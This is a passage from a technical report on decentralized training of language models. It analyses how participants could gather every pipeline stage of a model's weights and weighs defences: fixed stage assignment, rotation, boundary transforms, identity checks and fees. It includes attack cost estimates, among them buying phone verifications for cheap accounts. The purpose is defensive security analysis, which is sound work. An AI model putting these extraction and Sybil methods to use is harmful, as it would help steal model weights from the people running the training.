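| Rule | Existing nodes moved per join | Moves of the node that stays | Chance it has held all five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky assignment | 0 | 0 | 0% |
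| Proactive resampling | depends on when each node joined | 9 | 52% |
| Rotation, k = 4 | 3 | about 33 | 99.5% |
| Cuckoo, k = 4 | about 4 | about 45 | over 99.9% |
| Swapping the whole group | about 24 | about 270 | practically 100% |

Timed rotation leaks in the same way. Suppose a run has seven stages and assigns every node a random stage each day, which may be the one it already has. By the coupon collector formula, a node that stays for 40 days has a 0.985 chance of having held every stage, and collecting the full set takes 18 days on average. With sticky assignment, the same node would have seen one stage.

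| Time between moves | Draws per node in 40 days | Chance of coverage, one node | Chance of coverage, three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40 | 98.5% | almost 100% |
| 2 days | 20 | 70% | 99.9% |
| 4 days | 10 | 10% | 93% |
| 7 days | 6 | 0% | 61% |
| Never | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Slower rotation protects against one node but not against a small group. If nodes move once a week, a single node can collect at most six of the seven stages in 40 days, but three nodes together have a better than even chance of collecting all seven.

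Rotation also gives full sets to people who never meant to collect them. After 40 days of daily moves, about 110 of 112 nodes would have held all seven stages. Suppose each node belongs to a different person, everyone keeps their copies, and 5% of them are willing to share. Under sticky assignment with no turnover, the willing people would have about a 2% chance of holding a full set between them. With daily rotation, the chance would be over 99%, because almost any one of them would have a full set alone.

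The shards in such a set were saved at different times, which makes the set less useful to the collector. With daily moves among seven stages, the oldest shard is on average about 17 days older than the newest. If a 40-day run lowers its learning rate to zero along a cosine curve, a shard saved 17 days before the end misses about 12% of the learning rate summed over the run. The collector would probably have to do some repair training, but would start with a version of every layer.

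### Why Tor changes its entry guards less often

The anonymity network Tor faced a similar choice. Tor sends a user's traffic through several volunteer-run computers, called relays, so that no single relay reveals both who the user is and which site they are visiting. An attacker who runs the first and last relays can link the user to the site by matching the timing of the traffic at both ends. Dingledine (2011) explains in *Better guard rotation parameters* that if users choose new relays for every connection, even an attacker with a few relays will eventually hold both positions on the same connection. Tor therefore has each user keep the same first relay, or entry guard, for a long time. This limits the risk over many connections, though it doesn't make any single connection safer.

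Tor still replaced the guards periodically, and Tariq Elahi ran a simulation to measure how much this increased users' exposure to a hostile guard. The simulation used eight months of network records from 2011, according to the Tor Project's *Improving Tor's anonymity by changing guard parameters*. All users began with honest guards, and Elahi then added one small hostile guard to the 800 or so already there. *One Fast Guard for Life (or 9 months)* (Dingledine, Hopper and colleagues, 2014) reports that without scheduled rotation, 10% of users had used the hostile guard after eight months. With rotation, 14% had used it within three months, a rate nearly four times as high. Some users reached it even without scheduled rotation because they had to replace guards that went offline.

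Tor at the time gave each user three guards and replaced them after two to three months, according to *The move to a single guard node* (Kadianakis and Hopper, 2014). Dingledine and colleagues proposed a single guard kept for nine months. The effect of such a change can be estimated with a formula from the Tor Project's *Vanguard Rotation Statistics*, though it was written for relays further along the connection. If a share c of relays is hostile and a user makes d random choices, the chance of meeting at least one hostile relay is 1 − (1 − c)^d. With 1% hostile guards, replacing three guards every two and a half months means about 43 choices in three years and a 35% chance of meeting a hostile one. Replacing one guard every nine months means four choices and a 4% chance.

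Long-lived guards have disadvantages too. In *Raise our guard rotation period*, the Tor developer asn (2015) passes on a colleague's concern that nine-month lifetimes make certain attacks much more plausible. Hayes and Danezis (2015), in *Guard Sets for Onion Routing*, found that a single long-term guard would be the best choice in a network that never changed or failed. In a real network, an unusual choice of guard can help identify a user. Tor seems to have compromised on one guard with a lifetime of 120 days, according to the wiki page *Persistent Tor Entry Guards Introduction*.

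These percentages don't carry over to training runs, because one hostile guard can be enough to expose a Tor user, whereas a collector needs every stage. A Tor user with a hostile guard is at risk for as long as they keep it. Sticky assignment is more attractive for a training run because an attacker who stays on one stage gets only that stage, even after a year.

### When moving doesn't leak anything

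Frequent change helps the defender in proactive secret sharing. Secret sharing divides a secret, such as a cryptographic key, among several people so that none of them can reconstruct it alone. In the proactive version, they periodically replace their shares without changing the secret.

Suppose three people hold shares of 3, 5 and 2, which add up to the secret, 10. To refresh the shares, they jointly generate random numbers that add up to zero, say 4, −1 and −3, and each person adds one to their share. They now hold 7, 4 and −1, which still add up to 10. A thief who stole the 3 last month and steals the 4 and the −1 today gets 6 instead of 10. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that completely hides the secret from anyone missing a share. The thief therefore has to steal all three shares between two refreshes.

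Scheideler mentions that researchers had mostly studied such methods for systems with fixed membership, but the principle also works when participants move. If the share a participant takes away can no longer be combined with the other shares, the move hasn't given them a usable piece of the secret.

In a training run, rotating nodes makes sense only if old shards expire quickly compared with the time between moves. If shards stay useful for four days and nodes move daily, one node never has more than four useful shards and can't cover all seven stages. Five nodes have about 20 useful shards between them, which gives a 70% chance of a full set at any given time. With sticky assignment, five nodes could never cover more than five stages.

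Rotation can help an attacker who has at least as many nodes as there are stages, even if old shards expire immediately. If she has ten nodes in a run with seven stages, and each node gets an independent random stage, she has about a 10% chance of covering all seven at once. Under sticky assignment, she gets that chance once. If the run reassigns everyone daily and old shards expire at each move, she gets it every day and has a 99% chance of succeeding within 40 days. Rotation with immediate expiry is safe against attackers with fewer nodes than stages, because they can never cover every stage at once. Larger attackers are less of a concern in a run with many stages, where each reassignment gives them only a tiny chance.

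Expiry also doesn't stop participants who all save their shards at the same time. Those shards still work together however old they are, just as three shares from before a refresh still reconstruct the secret. Secret sharing relies on honest holders deleting their old shares, but a training run can't check whether contributors have deleted their old shards.

Late in training, the weights change too slowly to satisfy this rule, so an organiser who wants to rotate nodes needs a way to make old shards incompatible, such as boundary transforms.

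### The case for moving nodes anyway

If nodes never move, an attacker can increase its share of the network by not leaving. Anceaume, Ludinard and colleagues (2009), in *Analytical Study of Adversarial Strategies in Cluster-based Overlays*, showed that this can quickly subvert a peer-to-peer network, because honest members come and go while malicious ones stay. For example, suppose one in ten nodes is malicious at the start, as is one in ten newcomers, and honest nodes stay for an average of three days while malicious ones never leave. After 34 days, 71% of the nodes would be malicious. When Anceaume and colleagues gave every node a limited lifetime, after which it had to rejoin, the share of corrupted groups stayed bounded regardless of how many were corrupt at the start.

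Replacing members also helps a network recover from an attack. *OverChain* (Aradhya, Gilbert and Hobor, 2022) describes a network that keeps replacing the members of its groups, so it can regain honest majorities even after an attacker suddenly takes over a substantial fraction of the groups. In a training run, similar turnover could break up a group of nodes that had been corrupting one stage, but it couldn't repair damage already done to the weights.

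Moving nodes can also balance the load, as in SWARM, when many nodes leave one stage and too few newcomers arrive to replace them.

However, moving a node takes a lot of time in a large run. In Pluralis-8B, a node that changed stage would have needed about seven hours to catch up if it followed the newcomer procedure. If it changed stage every day, it would have spent 29% of its time catching up. Under the cuckoo rule with k = 4, forced moves would have taken up more than a third of all contributor time. Scheideler similarly criticizes limited lifetimes for using resources even when nobody is attacking.

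An organiser can get many of the benefits without giving contributors more stages:

- Load-directed placement of newcomers can do most of the balancing, as it did in Pluralis-8B.
- The organiser's own machines can fill the remaining gaps. If the organiser already holds the whole model, as Pluralis did, moving these machines reveals nothing new to anyone.
- A limited lifetime doesn't have to mean a new stage. The run can end each visit after a week, say, and make the contributor compete for a place again, but only on the stage they had before. This stops attackers from accumulating places by never leaving, and gives them no extra draws.

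Sticky assignment would also stop the join-leave attack, because a node that rejoined would return to the same stage. The cuckoo rule and similar schemes have to shuffle members because they assume that returning members can't be distinguished from new ones. A run with accounts may be able to distinguish them, if it can tie each identity to a stage and new identities are hard to get.

If contributors have to move between stages, each one can be restricted to a small fixed set. With two stages per node, the system can still break up a suspicious group or fill a gap, and no node has access to more than two of the seven stages. But an attacker could then cover all seven with as few as four nodes instead of seven.

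## Can the weights be changed so that shards from different times do not fit?

An organiser can rewrite the weights on both sides of a stage boundary so that the model gives the same answers, but an old copy of one stage no longer works with a new copy of the next. Long and colleagues presented this method at NeurIPS 2025 and call a model that uses it an Unextractable Protocol Model. The method matters most near the end of training and while the finished model is in use, because shards barely go stale by themselves then. An attacker who keeps rejoining with one machine collects shards that don't fit together. To get a working set, he has to hold every stage at almost the same moment, which takes at least S nodes.

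### Scrambling a boundary

Near the end of a stage, the node multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, V. Near the start of the next stage, another node multiplies the list it receives by a matrix U. Suppose V has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and U has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the list (3, 1) by V gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 and 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, so the first stage sends (3, 7). Multiplying that by U gives (10, 7).

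Now the node on stage 1 picks a random invertible matrix T, say with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). T turns (3, 7) into (−7, 3), and its inverse, T⁻¹, turns (−7, 3) back into (3, 7). Applying T and then T⁻¹ changes nothing, so the nodes can insert the pair at the boundary and give one factor to each side:

1. Stage 1 replaces V with VT, which has rows (−2, 1) and (−1, 0).
2. Stage 2 replaces U with T⁻¹U, which has rows (−1, −1) and (1, 0).
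3. Both nodes delete T and T⁻¹.

| Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Sent across the boundary | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | (3, 7) | (10, 7) |
| new | new | (−7, 3) | (10, 7) |
| old | new | (3, 7) | (4, −3) |
| new | old | (−7, 3) | (−4, 3) |

The two old shards work together, and so do the two new ones, but either pairing of an old shard with a new one gives the wrong answer. The lists are much longer in a real model. For Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models Long and colleagues tested, each list has 2,048 numbers, so T has about four million entries.

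The run repeats this at regular intervals, and each repetition starts a new transform step. The transforms multiply together, so after three of them V has become V × T₁ × T₂ × T₃. To join a copy of stage 1 from step 5 to a copy of stage 2 from step 8, an attacker needs the product T₆ × T₇ × T₈, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. He saw T₈ when it arrived at his node on stage 2, but not T₆ or T₇.

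Nobody can check that a node has deleted a transform, so the design accounts for nodes that keep them. If two neighbouring shards are only one step apart, the bridge matrix is a single transform that the attacker's own node received, so he can line the shards up. If they are two or more steps apart, the bridge matrix is a product of several transforms, and he lacks at least one of them.

### Why skip connections help

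So far, U depends only on the boundary before its stage and V only on the boundary after it. Suppose an attacker holds stages 1 and 2 together on Monday, and stages 2 and 3 together on Thursday. He can build a working stage 2 from Monday's U, which fits his stage 1, and Thursday's V, which fits his stage 3. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility. The attacker still needs to hold neighbouring stages at about the same time, but he can collect the pairs on different days.

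The skip connections in transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, close this gap. A transformer layer computes a correction and adds it to the list it received, which skips past the computation. With boundary transforms, the skipped list arrives scrambled by the incoming transform and has to leave scrambled by the outgoing one, or it won't add correctly to the correction. The stage therefore needs an extra matrix, Q, that undoes the incoming transform and applies the outgoing one.

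In the two-number example, suppose stage 2 receives (−7, 3), which stands for (3, 7), and the transform at its other boundary swaps the two numbers. The skipped list then has to leave as (7, 3). The matrix Q that turns (−7, 3) into (7, 3) has rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and it would change if either transform changed. Monday's Q therefore doesn't fit Thursday's stage 3, and Thursday's Q doesn't fit Monday's stage 1. Long and colleagues call this full incompatibility. The attacker can no longer combine the front of a stage from one day with the back from another, so every stage in his set has to come from about the same time.

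### The chance of collecting a matching set

Long and colleagues count an attack as successful if the attacker gets all S stages within three consecutive transform steps, because he could then convert the shards from the first and third steps to match the second. This slightly overstates what the attacker can do, because a shard from the first step and a neighbour from the third are two steps apart, and he would usually lack one of the transforms between them.

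As in their formula for a run without transforms, the system refills every slot at random at each step.

- The attacker misses a given stage for three steps with probability (1 − p)^(3R).
- He therefore gets it at least once in those steps with probability P₃ = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R), which is close to 3pR if 3pR is small.
- He gets all S stages in the same window with probability P₃^S.
- A run of T steps contains T − 2 such windows, so his overall chance is about (T − 2) × (3pR)^S, as long as that number is small.

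With partial incompatibility, he needs only each pair of neighbouring stages to come from the same window, which has probability P₃² for a given pair and window. He has T − 2 chances to get each pair and needs all S − 1 pairs, so his chance of success is about ((T − 2) × (3pR)²)^(S − 1).

The two formulas differ mainly in where T appears. With full incompatibility, doubling the length of the run doubles the attacker's chance. With partial incompatibility and 20 stages, doubling the length multiplies a small chance by up to 2^19, or about half a million, because the attacker keeps the pairs he has already found.

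The protection also depends heavily on the product of p and R. In a run with 20 stages and a transform every 30 seconds, p = 0.001 and R = 10 give the attacker a 3% chance of getting a given stage in a window, and about a 3 × 10⁻³¹ chance of getting all 20. With p = 0.01 and R = 30, those chances rise to 60% and about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Since there are 2,880 windows a day, the attacker would then succeed after about 11 days on average.

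| Average time to a usable set, 20 stages | p = 0.001, R = 10 | p = 0.01, R = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No transforms | 3 hours | 6 minutes |
| Partial incompatibility | 34 hours | minutes |
| Full incompatibility | over 10^24 years | 11 days |

Both cases fall within the range that Long and colleagues consider realistic. At the top of that range, with p = 0.01 and 100 replicas, the attacker would have a 37% chance of succeeding in each window, and the transforms would delay the attack by a minute or two.

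The approximation (3pR)^S is unreliable in these harder cases. For p = 0.01 and R = 30, it gives 12% per window, which is about 4,000 times too high. Long and colleagues advise keeping 3pR below about 0.2, but whether that is low enough depends on the number of stages. At 0.2, the average wait is hundreds of millions of years with 20 stages, but 54 days with seven. A run the size of Pluralis-8B, which has seven stages and about 16 replicas of most of them, would need a stricter limit.

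### One node is no longer enough

The 11-day figure assumes that every node changes stage every 30 seconds. In that example the run has 600 slots, and the attacker holds an average of six at a time. He can hope to get 20 stages in 90 seconds only because the formula reshuffles his slots twice in that time, which gives him about 18 draws.

If nodes keep their stage, he has only the six. The chance that a random arrangement gives him all 20 stages at once is about 2 × 10⁻¹², and he gets a new arrangement only as nodes leave and join. Even if the whole run reshuffled once a day, he would wait more than a billion years on average, compared with 11 days without sticky assignment and the two-step wait for newcomers. The wait prevents any machine from serving two stages within the same window.

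With those two rules in place, an attacker needs at least S nodes in the run at once, no matter how long he waits. In an ordinary run, a single node needs about 72 daily visits to collect all 20 stages. Under these rules, the same visits would give it shards from different days, and hardly any two of them would fit together.

The transforms do not stop an attacker who runs enough nodes at once. If a run with 20 stages and ten replicas places nodes at random in a fixed set of slots, she needs about 60 of its 200 slots on average to hold every stage. With load-directed placement and free places, 20 nodes can be enough, and they would cost $25 an hour at the GPU price Cruz paid. An organiser who adopts boundary transforms therefore has more reason to avoid pure load-directed placement, because holding many nodes at once becomes the main way to collect a model.

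An attacker can also collect all but one stage and train the missing one. Boundary transforms don't make this harder, because the shards she has come from the same window and fit each other. In the example with p = 0.01 and R = 30, settling for 19 of the 20 stages cuts the average wait from 11 days to about 18 hours. Replacing a single middle stage probably takes only a few percent of the original training compute, so this is often the better plan.

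The method works well against copies kept by participants who leave. In the earlier example with seven stages and 5% of holders willing to share, people who had left raised the chance of a full set to 52%. If only copies from the same minute or so fit together, those people's copies no longer help complete a set, and the chance falls to 0.2%. But the transforms don't stop people who save their shards at the same time. When training ends, every node holds a shard from the same final step.

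### Does the model still work?

In exact arithmetic, a boundary transform leaves the model's output unchanged, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors build up over thousands of transforms. If a matrix stretches some directions more than others, the error grows exponentially with the number of transforms. Long and colleagues therefore mostly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Their bound on the error for these matrices grows only in proportion to the number of transforms. They draw each matrix uniformly from all orthogonal matrices of the right size, so knowing how the system generates them doesn't help an attacker guess one.

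In a test on finished models, 10,000 transforms of Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B with 32-bit numbers changed perplexity, a measure of how well the models predict text, by less than 0.01 on Wikipedia. With the 16-bit formats that are common when serving models, the errors grew until the models were useless. The models stayed stable in every format when a high-precision copy of the weights was kept on disk, every transform was applied to that copy, and a rounded version was loaded onto the GPU each time.

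At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms take three and a half days, while a popular model may be in service for years. The team's error analysis suggests that running transforms for that long shouldn't be a problem. Its rough bound on the error after 10,000 transforms with the high-precision copy is one part in a million, and a year of transforms would raise that about a hundredfold, to one part in ten thousand.

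The method adds little overhead. For Llama 3.2 1B with a transform every 30 seconds, Long and colleagues report about 3% more delay, 0.1% more data sent, and 10% more GPU memory. The extra memory holds matrices like Q, and each layer needs four of them.

Training is more complicated because the optimizer stores information about past gradients, which a transform must also convert. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. Suppose a transform replaces two weights with mixtures of them, so that one of the new gradients is (a + b)/√2, where a and b are the old ones. Its square is (a² + 2ab + b²)/2. AdamW has stored averages of a² and b² but not of ab, so the node can't compute the new average. Long and colleagues therefore restrict the method to optimizers that store only an average of the gradient itself, such as Muon or plain gradient descent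 with momentum.

They trained GPT-2, an older language model design, in three sizes on 1.9 billion tokens with the Muon optimizer. They applied a transform every half a million tokens, about 3,800 times in all. The table gives the final error on unseen text (lower is better). ε measures how unevenly a transform stretches different directions.

| Transform | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
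| None | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Orthogonal | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| ε = 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| ε = 0.5 | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.13 |

Orthogonal transforms made no real difference to training, and neither did transforms with slightly uneven stretching. Stronger stretching ruined training, and at ε = 0.1 the damage was worst in the largest model. Applying a transform every 100 training steps added 1.6% to training time.

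### What it costs to repair a mismatched set

An attacker with a full set of shards from different days can still put them in order and train the result until it works. The excludability ratio again compares his costs with those of training from scratch. Long and colleagues treat his model as equivalent if it performs within a chosen tolerance of the original, such as half a point of perplexity. His costs include the computing he did for the run while collecting shards and any training afterwards. Someone who ignores the run and trains the same model alone has a ratio of 1. Without boundary transforms, a collector with a complete set from a finished model has a ratio close to 0, because taking part costs little compared with training a large model.

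To measure the ratio with transforms, Long and colleagues treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a separate stage and combined layers from different transform steps, so that none of them fitted its neighbours. The stitched model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. They then trained it on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to train the same model from scratch on the same text. They ran the test with Meta's released weights and with weights they had trained themselves.

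The ratio rises with the quality the attacker wants. Training from scratch took 20 billion tokens to reach a perplexity of 17, and the stitched model needed at least 80% as many. This is consistent with the results on removing layers, where inherited weights also saved less training at higher quality.

A ratio of 0.6 is far better for the defender than the few percent probably needed to replace one missing stage, but it is lower than Pluralis Research wants. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* describes models whose full weights nobody can obtain without using more computing power than it takes to train them, which would mean a ratio above 1.

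The figure of 0.6 may also be too high for a real run, because the test broke the connection between every pair of neighbouring layers, whereas a real stage contains several layers that still fit each other. Pluralis-8B had 32 layers in seven stages, so a collector with one shard of each stage would have only six broken connections out of 31. Long and colleagues mention that models with a few broken connections trained best at learning rates close to those for fine-tuning, while models with many trained best at rates close to those for training from scratch. This suggests that a set with few broken connections keeps much more of what the original learned. Their published repair figures are for the harder case, so the ratio an organiser would most want to know, for a run with seven or 20 stages, is still unknown.

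### The assumption behind the formulas

These odds hold only if an attacker who didn't receive a transform has no other way to line up shards from different steps. Long and colleagues acknowledge that participants see more than weights and transforms, and that this information could in principle reveal a bridge matrix. They argue that the conditions needed for this are unlikely to arise by chance, and that checks on participants' work would expose anyone who tried to create them. The argument is untested, and it relies on checks that Agora, for one, does not yet have.

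If an attacker could sometimes align neighbouring shards from different steps, he would no longer need to collect the whole model within one window. He could build it up from smaller matching pieces, so his odds would move from the formula for full incompatibility towards the one for neighbouring pairs. With p = 0.001 and R = 10, the first formula gives 10^24 years and the second gives 34 hours. If he could align any two neighbours, however far apart in time, the transforms would add almost no protection, and the excludability ratio would again be close to 0.

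Random orthogonal matrices make alignment difficult, but nobody seems to have proved that it is impossible. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes using them to hide a user's text from the server that runs a language model. It states that the method offers no formal cryptographic guarantee and only replaces an easy attack with the much harder problem of aligning weights. This caution applies even more strongly to boundary transforms, because an attacker can save his shards and wait for a better method. No independent team seems to have published an attempt to break the scheme, so all the evidence for its strength comes from the company that designed it.

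Long and colleagues also assume that most participants are honest and warn that security weakens if a large share are not. According to the formulas, with 20 stages, doubling the attacker's share from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the attacker's chance of success in each window nearly 800,000-fold.

### From simulation to a live run

All the experiments ran on single machines, and the largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters. There is no public sign that any open run has used boundary transforms. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B with AdamW, which the method doesn't support. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists four papers as the system's research foundations, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* is not one of them.

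Changing the optimizer is probably easier than synchronizing the transforms. In a run with many replicas, an example can pass through any node on each stage, so all the replicas on both sides of a boundary have to apply the same transform at the same moment, which is hard over home connections. In Pluralis-8B there was often at least one node that failed completely to average its weights with the others. This did little harm, because its weights only drifted slightly until a later round. But if a node missed a transform, the next stage couldn't use the lists it sent at all.

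Newcomers would also need a different way to catch up. In Pluralis-8B, newcomers updated an old checkpoint piece by piece with current averages. If the weights had changed form since the checkpoint, the old and new pieces wouldn't match.

Old checkpoints would also undermine the secrecy. Checkpoints of different stages saved at the same step fit together no matter when people download them. If a run hands out the same checkpoints for seven hours, as Pluralis-8B did, the window for collecting matching stages is seven hours, not 90 seconds. An organiser who wants the full benefit has to give each newcomer the current weights.

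Random transforms would also conflict with Agora's compression, which shrinks the data between stages about a hundredfold by confining it to a small set of directions that all stages share. The transforms would give each boundary its own directions, so the designers would have to make the two methods compatible.

Transforms during training can be less frequent than every 30 seconds. With a transform every 100 training steps, as in the team's measurement of training time, each transform step in Pluralis-8B would have lasted about 83 minutes. The window for collecting a matching set would have been just over four hours. A newcomer would have had to wait almost three hours for a shard, which is less than the median wait for a place in that run.

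## What do identity checks, reputation and limits per identity add?

Sticky assignment, waiting periods and caps per account only work if the organisers can tell participants apart. If an attacker can open new accounts freely, he can get around a limit of one stage per account by opening more of them. The limit then only adds to the cost of collecting every stage. With seven stages, cheap accounts and no compulsory wait, a full set might cost about $16. Organisers can raise that to thousands of dollars, mainly by making newcomers keep a machine in the run for a while before they receive a shard, but honest newcomers then have to do the same.

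### What Douceur proved

In a 2002 paper, Douceur found that one participant in a network can nearly always pass for several if no trusted authority vouches for who is who. This holds even under assumptions that favour the defender: every message arrives, nobody can block anyone else's traffic, and everyone can use ordinary cryptography.

Without an authority, a network can test strangers by setting each one a task that uses up some resource. Someone with ρ times as much of that resource as the weakest acceptable participant can then pass as ρ participants. Avraham and colleagues report that contributors to Pluralis-8B had between 80 GB and 2 TB of RAM, and download speeds of up to 7.7 Gbit/s, compared with a required minimum of 200 Mbit/s. A test of memory alone would let the machine with the most RAM pass as 25 of the smallest, and a test of bandwidth alone would let the fastest pass as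 38 machines at the minimum speed.

The tests also have to be simultaneous, though Douceur notes an exception for storage. A network can give each identity a large file of random data and keep requesting excerpts, so that nobody can use the same disk space for two identities, but the files then fill most of the disk. Training imposes a similar limit without a separate test, since a GPU that is busy with one stage can't do a full share of work on another. But once the node leaves the run, the same GPU can support a new identity.

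The network can also admit newcomers whom existing members vouch for. If each newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker with q accepted identities can vouch for as many more as he likes. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with one weak machine can gain several identities by passing the tests of one group of q members after another. With 100 members and q = 5, he could get 20 identities, more than the 18 needed on average to collect every stage of a seven-stage model.

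Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without an authority unless three conditions hold:

- All participants have nearly the same resources.
- Everyone tests all the identities at the same time.
- Newcomers need more vouchers than there are dishonest participants.

He thought that no large network could meet them.

This result doesn't apply to a network with a central authorizer like Agora's, because Douceur's proofs only cover networks without one. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate these attacks. But the survey notes that Douceur gives no way to ensure that each person gets only one certificate. In practice somebody has to check by hand or in person, which can be expensive and slow. The authority also has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

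Some systems rely on an authority without quite intending to. One of Douceur's examples is a storage network that identifies machines partly by internet address, so it depends on the body that allocates addresses. Another is a platform that uses keys built into the hardware, so it depends on the company that issues them. He warns that a change in the outside system can undermine everyone who relies on it. Agora identifies contributors by their Hugging Face accounts, so unless Pluralis adds its own checks, Agora's limits per account are only as strong as Hugging Face's checks on who opens an account.

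### Three limits and how many identities they require

A run can cap the number of different stages that an identity may ever hold. With a cap of k, an attacker needs at least S/k identities, rounded up, to collect all S stages. She reaches that minimum only if no two of her identities get the same stage. If the run picks k different stages at random for each identity, she needs roughly two to three times the minimum on average. The averages in the table come from the coupon collector formula, extended to identities that each draw k stages.

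| Stages allowed per identity | Minimum, 7 stages | Average, 7 stages | Minimum, 13 stages | Average, 13 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 18.2 | 13 | 41.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.6 | 7 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.4 | 5 | 13.0 |

The strictest rule, in the top row, permanently ties all of an identity's nodes to one stage. An attacker then needs at least S identities, and S × H_S on average under random assignment. But honest contributors who return when their stage is full have to wait, even if other stages are short of machines. Allowing each identity a second stage would solve most of these cases, but it would roughly halve the number of identities an attacker needs.

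A cap on nodes per identity, such as the five per account in Agora's documentation, only indirectly limits how many stages an attacker can collect. To hold every stage at once, she needs at least two accounts for seven stages and three for 13. If nodes are placed at random, she needs about four and nine accounts on average. But if she can wait, one account is enough, because the cap doesn't stop her from withdrawing a node and rejoining until she has seen every stage. Organisers who are worried about this should therefore count the stages each account has seen as well as its nodes. They have to count by account because anyone can generate a new cryptographic key for a node for free.

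### What a full set of identities costs

If each identity is good for only one stage, or a few, the attacker's bill is

cost = identities needed × (price of an identity + cost of the required stay − rewards earned meanwhile).

The required stay is the time for which an identity must keep a machine in the run before it receives its shard.

Many websites check new accounts by sending a code to a phone number, and sellers openly offer ways past this check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices for the year to July 2025 of $0.26 per verification with a US number, $0.10 with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. The figures come from *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), which tracks prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. When the researchers tried to verify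 US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. Even at a 21% success rate and with no refunds, a working verification at the average US price would cost only about $1.24.

We price the stay at $1.25 an hour per GPU, the rate Cruz paid for datacentre GPUs. A consumer card may rent for less, which would reduce this part of the bill proportionally. The table assumes that each identity gets one random stage and that the run pays no rewards.

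| Price of an identity | Stay before the shard | Cost, 7 stages | Cost, 13 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | half an hour | $16 | $37 |
| $0.26 | one week | $3,800 | $8,700 |
| $4.93 | one week | $3,900 | $8,900 |
| $100 | half an hour | $1,800 | $4,200 |
| $100 | one week | $5,600 | $12,800 |

Renting a GPU for a one-week stay costs $210 per identity, so the price difference between a US and a Japanese phone number hardly matters. An identity check would have to cost the attacker about $100 per identity to be comparable to the rental.

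The stay counts only if a node has to complete it before receiving its shard. But a node can't train a stage without that stage's weights, so newcomers would have to do something else at first. One option is to start everyone on the same stage and move them to a permanent one after a week. An attacker's identities would then all see the same stage in their first week. She would need about 15 identities to collect seven stages instead of 18, but would have to pay to run each one for a week. The shared stage would also need room for all the newcomers. Another option is to start newcomers as what Agora calls trainers, which pass data between stages and need neither weights nor a GPU. But a trainer sees the inputs and outputs of every stage, which are useful for training a replacement.

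Rewards can cancel out the rent an attacker pays to stay in a run. Agora has so far given contributors only points, which have no financial value. According to Pluralis' *Points & Leaderboard*, they earn these for the computing they do, plus a small hourly credit for being present. IOTA pays miners a fixed amount for each piece of work they process, according to Quinque and colleagues. If such payments just covered an attacker's rent, 18 identities would cost him about $5 in total, however long he stayed. If the run paid $1.50 an hour for a machine that rents for $1.25, he would profit by about $760 while collecting seven stages with one-week stays.

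This is hard to avoid, because organisers who want contributors to rent machines have to pay them at least the rent, and a patient attacker will receive the same pay. The organisers could withhold all payment until a contributor has stayed for a month, so that one-week visits earn nothing. But a contributor whose machine breaks down after three weeks would also lose the money.

### Newcomers' dues, fees and deposits

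*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied what happens when people can shed a bad reputation by changing their names. In its model, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get one point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets two points and the other player loses one. Everyone can look up what a name has done.

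If players can't change their names, they can punish a cheat the next time they meet, so cooperating is in everyone's interest. If new names are free, cheats can come back as newcomers. Established players can prevent this by sometimes cheating newcomers. Newcomers accept this because they will be treated better later, and established players don't cheat one another because they would have to start again as newcomers.

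Friedman and Resnick proved that if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, the group loses about 5% of the points it would earn from full cooperation. Newcomers bear most of this loss, although most have done nothing wrong, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

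An unpaid first week would work as dues of this kind. In the model, though, players change names to escape the consequences of cheating that others have seen. Nobody sees a contributor copy a shard, so a collector has no bad reputation to escape and changes identity only to get another stage. The dues therefore wouldn't punish copying, but the collector would have to work an unpaid week for every draw.

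They also cost everyone else money. If each of the 176 operators in Pluralis-8B had rented one machine for an unpaid week at $1.25 an hour, together they would have spent about $37,000, nearly ten times what the same rule would cost someone collecting seven stages. Newcomers could do useful work during the week, so the money wouldn't all be wasted, but a rule like this could easily drive away more contributors than collectors.

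Entry fees are simpler, but the same fee matters more to some people than to others. Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can keep out poorer players who would have behaved well, and that the best compromise often fails to stop the richest cheats. A $100 fee might deter a hobbyist who wants to try a gaming PC on a training run, but it would not deter a company that expects to get a model worth a million dollars.

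A stake is a deposit that a participant loses if he breaks the rules. It works well against bad computation, because the organisers can repeat the work and show the error. An attacker who only copies layers never gives them a reason to keep the deposit, so he gets it back and loses only the interest. At 5% a year, a $1,000 deposit costs him about $1 a week, or about $17 a week for 18 identities. If he uses the identities one after another, he can reuse the same $1,000.

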